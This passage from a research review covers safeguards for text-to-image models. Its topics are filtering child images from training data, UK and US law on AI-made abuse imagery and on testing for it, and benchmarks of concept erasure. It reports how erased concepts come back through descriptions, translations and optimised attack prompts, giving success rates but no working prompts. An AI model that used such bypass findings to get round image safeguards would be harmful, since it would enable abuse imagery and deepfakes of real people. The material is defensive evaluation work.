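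The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who learns from failures may need fewer attempts, so the result is only a rough guide.

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose how long the safeguard must hold, for example 20 years, and check whether the expected number of attempts needed to defeat it would take that long. This standard is extremely demanding. If each picture takes five seconds, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million.

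### What the filtered models still drew

The researchers could not test real abuse material for ethical and legal reasons, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They filtered the concept "child" out of the data and kept "wearing glasses", which took the place of sexual content. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

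They then trained models from scratch, using the Stable Diffusion 1 design, on filtered and unfiltered versions of CC3M and LAION-Face. The paired models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, so any difference between them should come from the filter. Human raters judged how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident.

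Filtering made the combination harder to produce. On a seven-point scale, raters were between 1.8 and 2.4 points less confident about pictures from the filtered models. But a user would still have needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of success, which implies that more than one attempt in five succeeded. Twelve requests are too few for a provider to spot a determined user by volume alone.

With the same prompting approach, the filtered model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed only 9 attempts. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering would protect commercial models even less, since those models are trained on far more data. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in content. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, which may have helped that model more than the number of pictures did.

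The filter raised the apparent age of the children more than it prevented them from appearing. In the successful pictures, raters put the average age at about 7½ for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. Perhaps the filtered models were working partly from pictures of young adults. The higher apparent age offers some protection for younger children, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

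The study found that filtering did not protect open-weight models, although Thorn had addressed its recommendation to developers of open-source models. Filtering may still help with a closed model as one safeguard among several. The study tested it alone, and a hosted service would normally also check prompts and generated images.

It is uncertain how closely the stand-in resembles real abuse material. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while abuse material can involve whole bodies and poses that may be harder for a model to combine with a child, so the true number of attempts could be higher than 12. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this, because generating the real material is illegal where they work.

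### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes some examples of the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues tested for side effects on three concepts that often appear with children, generating 50 pictures of each concept from every model.

The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing a playground and sometimes drew something else, but the CC3M model did not have this problem. This is probably because LAION-Face only includes pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playground pictures. More than half of CC3M's pictures show no people, which left enough pictures of empty playgrounds to learn from.

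Filtering did not make it harder for the models to draw women, and it sometimes made it easier to draw mothers, perhaps because fewer children appeared in the images. But the mothers looked older to raters, and the LAION-Face model was more likely to draw women and mothers as paintings or other stylised images. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they did not measure this.

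These are changes in proportion, like those debiasing tries to correct. In all but two comparisons, a standard measure of image quality showed no significant change after filtering. A developer who relied on that measure could conclude that filtering had no side effects and release a model that makes mothers look older.

Some of the damage came from pictures that the filter had removed by mistake. With a more careful filter, which missed slightly more children, the LAION-Face model no longer drew mothers as significantly older or women as significantly more stylised. But the CC3M model then drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Larger datasets would probably make all these things easier to draw, since more examples would survive. They would not necessarily restore the balance, because the filter would still remove pictures of young mothers with toddlers more often than pictures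 of older women alone.

### What the law covers

The amount of AI-made abuse material is growing quickly. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, identified 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count only what the charity's analysts found, so they also depend on where the analysts looked.

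Recent laws deal with abusive images, the tools that make them and the platforms that spread them. In the United Kingdom, making, possessing or distributing AI-made CSAM was already illegal before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, as the UK government (2026) confirmed in its factsheet on the Act. The law did not, however, cover models optimised to produce it. The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not come into force by August 2026.

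The government states that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It therefore does not target general-purpose models that can combine two lawful concepts. This is sensible, since otherwise almost any capable image model might be illegal, but it leaves developers to judge how to handle the combination problem.

The Act treats "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people, differently. Since 29 June 2026, making or supplying one has been an offence with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider that it was made or supplied for that use. Developers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images without consent. Erasing nudity from a model could plausibly count as one of these steps.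 The courts would decide whether it was enough, and a developer who knew that users could easily undo the edit would have a weaker case.

The same Act requires online platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. Platforms must also take down copies they identify as the same or substantially the same. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Act makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and lets ministers regulate illegal AI-generated content more broadly.

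In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can help people after deepfakes of them appear online, but it does not require the companies behind the models to stop users from making them.

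According to Thorn, which contributed to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the code expects companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat such material as a systemic risk. A separate Child Sexual Abuse Regulation has taken much longer, and the IWF launched a petition urging lawmakers to "finally pass" it as negotiations resumed in Brussels.

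These measures mostly apply after someone has made an abusive image or a tool intended for making one. None of them requires a developer to keep images of children separate from adult content in the training data.

### Why testing is legally risky

Developers cannot freely test whether a model can produce CSAM, because a successful test creates an illegal image. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. They therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

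There are good reasons for strict laws. An exception for testing could give offenders an excuse, and a generated image may resemble a real child. Someone also has to store the results securely and perhaps look at them. Thorn argues, however, that offenders will test the models anyway, so a ban mainly keeps the people responsible for the safeguards from learning what offenders already know.

The UK's 2026 Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test a model for prohibited material. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. According to the memorandum, ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it, and the regulations can include fines for testers who break the rules. No one can be authorised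 under the Act until Parliament approves the regulations.

Researchers without such permission have to test indirectly. Thorn suggests assessing separately whether a model can generate adult sexual content and whether it can generate images of children. If it does both well and is good at combining concepts, the risk that it can produce abusive images is probably high. This test suits a model whose developer has tried to remove one of the two concepts, because it can show whether the removal worked. It is less useful for a general-purpose model that has both, because it cannot show whether a safeguard against combining them works.

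Harmless stand-ins have a similar limit. Asking a model for an image of a child wearing glasses can show whether it still combines two concepts after filtering, but an output filter designed to catch abuse would rightly let that image through. Both substitutes therefore test what the model can draw but not the safeguards around it. Only authorised testers can test those safeguards directly, and other researchers may be unable to repeat their work.

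Even lawful testing has trouble proving that a model is safe, because the rarer a failure is, the more pictures a tester must generate to rule it out. By the attempts formula, a tester who generates 2,995 pictures and finds none abusive can be 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of prompt is below 0.001. Showing that it is below one in 42 million, as the 20-year standard would require, would take about 126 million pictures without a single failure. The tester would also have to guess which prompts an offender would use. Creţu and colleagues accept that, under their own measure, a handful of attempts is enough to show that a safeguard is inadequate, but a large number does not establish that it is adequate against highly motivated people who are in no hurry.

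## How the tests differ and where the aims conflict

A developer could edit one image model to stop it from generating a particular woman's face, balance the demographics of its pictures of chief executives and block abusive images. Each edit needs a different test, and the table compares what each test must show.

| Aim | What must change | What must survive | Who makes it fail | Unit of measurement | Tolerable failure rate | What would count as proof |
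|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Pictures that identify one person | Other people, including namesakes and look-alikes | Someone looking for that person, perhaps with her photograph | Each person | Close to zero for every person | Neither people who know her nor an independent face recogniser can identify her, whatever the prompt or photograph |
| Bias mitigation | Each group's share when the prompt leaves it open | Every group, and the user's ability to ask for one | An ordinary user who isn't trying to | A large set of pictures | A gap of a few percentage points | Counts over many open prompts, plus a check that specific prompts still work |
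| Abuse prevention | Unsafe pictures, however the user asks | Lawful pictures that resemble them, such as medical ones | A determined abuser who learns from failures | Attempts needed for one success | Low enough that abusers give up or get caught | Strictly nothing; the best evidence is that skilled attackers with users' level of access keep failing |

No common standard sets these rates. For anonymity, the closest is the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, which requires that the likelihood of obtaining anyone's data be insignificant. For bias, UCE's debiasing algorithm stops at a gap of five percentage points. For abuse, the rate depends on how long people keep trying and whether a provider is monitoring them.

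Bias mitigation is the only aim for which ordinary sampling can show whether the edit worked. The developer can choose a fair sample of prompts in advance, and about 385 pictures are then enough to estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Testers of anonymity and abuse prevention have to guess which prompts someone would use to make the edit fail.

### Describing a concept without naming it

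The simplest way to get around an erased name is to describe the thing without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests how well erasure holds up against such implicit prompts. The benchmark, published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content.

Five of its 13 measures test how well a method erases a concept, using the concept's name, the name fused with another word ("cutecat"), synonyms, and short and long descriptions written by ChatGPT. Two more test how well the method retains random concepts and concepts similar to the target. The other six cover editing time, time per picture, computation, image quality, gender bias and ethnic bias.

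The researchers tested UCE, ESD, MACE and two other fine-tuning methods, CA and FMN. CA trains the model to treat the target as a broader concept, such as "animal" for "cat", and FMN trains cross-attention to ignore the target's words. FMN ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the rest on 1.4. CA and FMN barely erased objects. With CA, the named object was absent from 16.5% of pictures, compared with 5.7% for the unedited model.

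MACE did best on named objects. The table compares its scores with the original model's. The first four numeric columns show the percentage of images without the target, and the last two show how often similar concepts still appeared correctly.

| Domain | Named, original | Named, MACE | Long description, original | Long description, MACE | Similar concepts, original | Similar concepts, MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
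| Objects | 5.7 | 98.6 | 23.2 | 70.5 | 94.5 | 79.4 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Art styles | 32.2 | 96.4 | 89.1 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 58.1 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 | 81.4 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Logos | 57.3 | 89.8 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 39.2 | 34.7 |

MACE's erasing ability for objects falls from 98.6 with names to 70.5 with long descriptions. UCE's falls less, from 82.6 to 73.8. A developer who tested only names would therefore pick MACE, which does slightly worse than UCE on long descriptions.

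Most of MACE's excellent celebrity scores on descriptions are due to the original model, which already failed to draw the right person from 92.5% of long descriptions and 96.0% of short ones. MACE did reduce recognisable pictures from 7.5% to 2.4% for the long descriptions. The benchmark does not test users who supply a photograph, so this reduction is little evidence of how well MACE would work in that case.

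Erasure scores are lowest for unsafe content, and they look even worse against the original model's results. With long descriptions, 39.4% of the original model's pictures were unsafe, compared with 34.5% after erasure with MACE and 29.3% with ESD.

The supplement to *EMMA* reports two checks. In the first, four native English speakers read 94 of the descriptions and chose the concept from five options. They were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, so most of the prompts do describe what they should. The second compared the chosen detector's labels with human labels on four kinds of object. The agreement score was 0.97 for the original model's pictures but only about 0.68 for pictures from edited models. Erasure may not be the whole cause, because some of the edited models' pictures came from descriptions, and these may be harder to label. Either way, differences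 of a few points between methods mean little. Similar celebrities scored seven points better after MACE than before, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Edited models also took roughly two to eight times as long to make a picture. According to the supplement, the delay comes from inefficient code, and all the methods except CA use about as many calculations per picture as the original model.

### From a score to a number of attempts

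We can compare erasing ability across aims more easily by converting it into the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance that the erasure fails at least once. If attempts are independent, MACE's score of 81.4 on named unsafe content corresponds to 15 attempts, and its score of 97.3 on named celebrities corresponds to 110.

| Prompt | Attempts, original model | Attempts, MACE |
|---|---|---|
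| Celebrity, named | 2 | 110 |
| Celebrity, long description | 39 | 124 |
| Unsafe content, named | 4 | 15 |
| Unsafe content, long description | 6 | 8 |

The edit makes a large difference for celebrities but almost none when someone describes unsafe content at length. Even 110 attempts would take only about 14 minutes at the speed measured in the benchmark.

These figures are averages across 50 celebrities, but a person who wants anonymity needs to know how often erasure fails for her. The same average could mean that 45 of the 50 had disappeared completely while the other five were each still recognisable in 27% of their pictures. Ten attempts would then usually be enough to get a recognisable picture of any one of those five.

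Low failure rates also depend heavily on the test. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 33 concepts, with 16,000 prompts per concept. MACE left ten celebrities recognisable in 0.2% of pictures, which implies about 1,500 attempts instead of 110. However, the benchmark used different celebrities and prompts, and the unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, drew the right person only 63% of the time. The ranking of the aims is more stable than the failure rates, since celebrities were again the easiest to erase and unsafe content the hardest. Depending on the method, 27% to 60% of pictures still contained unsafe content, compared with 65% for the unedited model.

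Moon and colleagues also translated prompts into five other languages. With CA (which they call AC), recognisable celebrities appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% of those from translated prompts. Names mostly stay the same in translation, so the surrounding words probably caused the increase. A company that checks a woman's name only in English prompts could miss pictures that still show her.

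The number of attempts needed to produce a particular kind of picture doesn't measure bias. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one male chief executive, a perfectly balanced model needs five attempts and a model that draws men 94% of the time needs two. Those counts are close even though the second model is badly skewed. Generating more pictures makes the estimate of the share of men more accurate, but it doesn't give the user more chances to defeat a debiasing edit, because no single picture would count as defeating it.

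### Damage to neighbouring concepts

All three aims require the model to keep its other concepts, and erasure most damages those similar to the target. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built the EraseBench benchmark to measure this damage in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. They erased a concept such as "cat", then asked the model for synonyms such as "kitten", which should also disappear, and for similar things such as "tiger", which should remain. Two of the five methods they tested, AdvUnlearn and Receler, train against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

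The table shows how often CLIP recognised each concept, in percent. The figures should be low for erased concepts and their synonyms but high for similar concepts.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
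| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE barely harms similar objects, but it leaves the erased object recognisable in over 40% of pictures. Receler erases artists best, but it loses about two-thirds of the recognisable pictures in similar artists' styles. Stronger erasure does not always do more harm to similar concepts, though. On objects, Receler removes far more of the target than ESD does and preserves similar objects about equally well.

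The damage was greater within a narrow category. After Receler erased concepts such as "goldfish", recognition of related concepts such as "koi" fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. Erasing one of a pair of associated concepts, such as the sun and the moon, reduced recognition of the other from 88.5% to 57.5% with Receler, but only to 86.1% with UCE. Amara and colleagues conclude that many current methods are not ready for real-world use. That seems right for preventing abuse in a school app, but an artist who only wants to make imitation less convenient might reasonably accept a weaker method.

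After a category is erased, a model may also still draw its members. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark of 5,056 prompts that combine 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials, and uses it to test six erasure methods. After an edit to erase "vehicle", models still drew cars and red cars. In seven of the 11 categories (the paper counts eight), every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of pictures when prompts named its members. Erasing only the word "violence" may be similarly ineffective, because violence is also a broad category with many members, although SEE covers only objects.

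When the target was a single object, the methods worked better but still left it in about 23–35% of pictures. Recognition of the concepts they should have preserved fell from about 92% to 53–67%. The edited models also applied words describing the erased object to other things more often, in 52–62% of pictures, up from about 35%. For example, given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model drew a wooden bird.

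Moon and colleagues chose neighbours differently, taking the 100 dictionary words that CLIP placed closest to each target and generating ten pictures of each word. The original model drew the requested thing 59% of the time. That fell to 54% with UCE, 31% with MACE, 26% with ESD and 13% with SA. The original model drew bananas in eight of ten pictures, but after erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, UCE drew them in six and ESD in two. Ten pictures are too few to judge UCE on bananas, but the averages over 100 words and 33 concepts are much more reliable.

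When the aim is anonymity, the neighbouring concepts that erasure might damage are other people. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) erased 100 well-known people one at a time, using UCE and two fine-tuning methods, SPARE and MUNBa. In one example, erasing George W. Bush with SPARE also damaged the model's ability to generate Tony Blair, but not Arnold Schwarzenegger.

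The researchers tried to predict whom an edit would harm using four measures of similarity, based on text, images, the model's internal activity and facts about each person. None was reliable across methods and tasks. A company therefore can't rely on checking only the people who look or sound most like the erased person.

With SPARE, pictures of more famous people also tended to be damaged more. But this result came from one of 49 measures, so it could be due to chance. That measure compares the structure of pictures from before and after the edit, and a mistake with the random seeds made such comparisons noisier. Either way, damage to pictures of private people could go unnoticed, because few testers would know what those people should look like.

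### Whether erasure worsens bias

An edit that damages neighbouring concepts unevenly could also upset the balance between groups. Wei and colleagues write that ESD "consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias", but their figures contradict the claim about ethnicity and only weakly support the one about gender.

The researchers generated matching pictures from prompts that differed only in the person, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" walking down a street with an umbrella. Their score is

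$$B_a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f\big(I_n^{(i)},I_{\text{ref}}^{(i)}\big)-f\big(I_n^{(i)},I_a^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

where $I_n$ is the picture from the neutral prompt, $I_{\text{ref}}$ shows the reference group (men or white people), $I_a$ shows the group they are compared with, and $f$ is the similarity between two pictures. A positive score means that the neutral picture looks more like the reference group. The paper measures similarity with CLIP, which compares content, and the supplement adds SSIM, which compares visual structure. The table shows the scores for ESD.

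| What ESD erased | Women, CLIP | Black people, CLIP | Asian people, CLIP | Women, SSIM | Black people, SSIM | Asian people, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Objects | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Celebrities | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Art styles | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
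| Unsafe content | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Logos | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

The CLIP score for gender rises in every domain, to as much as 0.014, while those for ethnicity fall or stay the same. With SSIM, both ethnicity scores fall in every domain and the gender score hardly changes.

The rises in all five domains aren't independent evidence of a pattern, because every domain uses the same 15 sets of gender prompts and the same baseline, the original score of 0.005. If that score happened to be low by chance, all five comparisons would show a rise. The tables include no margins of error.

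The researchers reply that small averages can hide large individual changes. They show pictures of two people riding an elephant, made before and after ESD erased "cat" from the model. The CLIP difference went from −0.106 to 0.092, and the neutral picture now clearly resembled the one of men. An unrelated edit can therefore change who appears in a particular picture, but this example doesn't show that such changes usually favour men, since other prompts could change in the opposite direction.

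The SSIM scores don't fit the supplement's further suggestion that more training leads to a larger shift in bias, which is based on CA and ESD having trained for the most steps. FMN trained for only 35 steps, yet its score for Black people fell from 0.105 to about 0.01, a far larger change than any of ESD's. FMN may not have made the model fairer, though. It also reduced correct pictures of random objects from 92.9% to 75.0%, and a damaged model could score near zero because its neutral pictures no longer resemble any group.

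Benitez Pereira and colleagues adapted the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations, to the features of generated pictures. After erasure, associations between traits such as gender and occupation tended to weaken with all three methods, rather than being amplified. With SPARE, they weakened most for stereotypical pairs such as "male" and "politician". The researchers think erasure damages what the model has learned in general, including stereotypes, which would be a poor way to achieve fairness.

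Their test used pictures of named people, so it doesn't show what happens when someone asks for "a politician". The similarity score in *EMMA* doesn't measure how many men and women appear. The evidence so far doesn't establish that erasure generally worsens bias. To find out, researchers would need to count people in several hundred pictures per open prompt, before and after an edit, and repeat the edit for many targets.

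### When one aim gets in the way of another

Erasure can make debiasing harder even when it doesn't favour any group, because a developer can't balance men and women in a model that has trouble drawing people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that three methods for erasing nudity, AdvUnlearn, AGE and STEREO, could also prevent the model from drawing a person when the prompt was simply "A person". Pictures of nudity nearly always contain people, so pushing the model away from those pictures can also push it away from people.

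*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with SalUn, which uses a set of unsafe images to learn what to erase. SalUn associated the whole human body with nudity and damaged unrelated body parts in the generated images. Methods that learned from safe images avoided this.

To detect such damage, Kim and colleagues use CLIP to test whether "person" fits a picture better than 80 unrelated objects. The share of pictures that pass agreed closely with human counts across several targets and methods (a correlation of 0.905). The main exception was STEREO, which degraded people so much that CLIP often failed to recognise them. A classifier would also be unreliable at sorting those people by gender, so any measured balance would be unreliable too.

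UCE's combined model showed that gentler edits can coexist in one model, but a school would need much stronger suppression than that model achieved. In that case, it makes sense to erase first, then debias, then test the erasure again.

Anonymity could also affect debiasing, depending on what each erased name is redirected to. In *EMMA*, UCE redirected names to "celebrity" and MACE to "person". A request for an erased Black actress would then return whoever the model usually draws for that word. One such edit hardly matters, but thousands could make some groups appear less often in pictures of famous people, an effect that none of the benchmarks measures.

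Preventing abuse often damages neighbouring concepts, but the amount of damage depends heavily on the method. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, SLD, ESD and MACE all left unsafe content in about 34% of pictures. Neighbouring concepts appeared correctly 54% of the time with SLD, 12% with ESD and 13% with MACE, compared with 61% for the original model. SLD is the best of the three on these figures, but it protects only hosted models, so a developer who publishes weights may have to accept more damage to neighbouring concepts.

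A single ranking hides such choices. UCE had the best average rank of the seven methods because it preserved other concepts and image quality well and took under a minute, but it came sixth for both removing the target and resisting attacks. On unsafe content, prompts optimised to recover the concept succeeded 78.0% of the time against UCE and 79.6% against the original model. UCE could suit a debiasing project, but it would be a poor choice for the school.

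The damage to neighbouring concepts also depends on which pictures the developer chooses to preserve. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used SPARE to erase "football field" twice and measured the damage to indoor basketball courts by the change in CLIP score. The score fell by 15.5 points when the preserved pictures included no other sports scenes, and by only 0.1 when they consisted entirely of them. This was a small trial with one target, but it suggests that developers can prevent some of the damage if they know which neighbours to protect.

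A newer method may reduce the conflict further. *Beyond Text Prompts* combines many descriptions of the target with example pictures to help the model distinguish the target from things that look like it. The table shows the results of its test with guns and cameras. "Recovered by attack" is the share of optimised prompts that made the model generate the gun again.

| Method | Guns recovered by attack (%) | Cameras drawn correctly (%) |
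|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92.5 |
| UCE | 36 | 87.3 |
| ESD | 20 | 68.3 |
| Co-Erasing | 10 | 39.7 |
| New method (TICoE) | 2 | 92.1 |

Among the four earlier results, greater resistance to this attack comes with the loss of more cameras. TICoE does best on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But the researchers designed both the method and the camera test, and their published test of neighbours covers only guns and a kind of fish. Nudity will probably be harder, because a medical illustration or a life drawing may contain the features that the edit is meant to remove.
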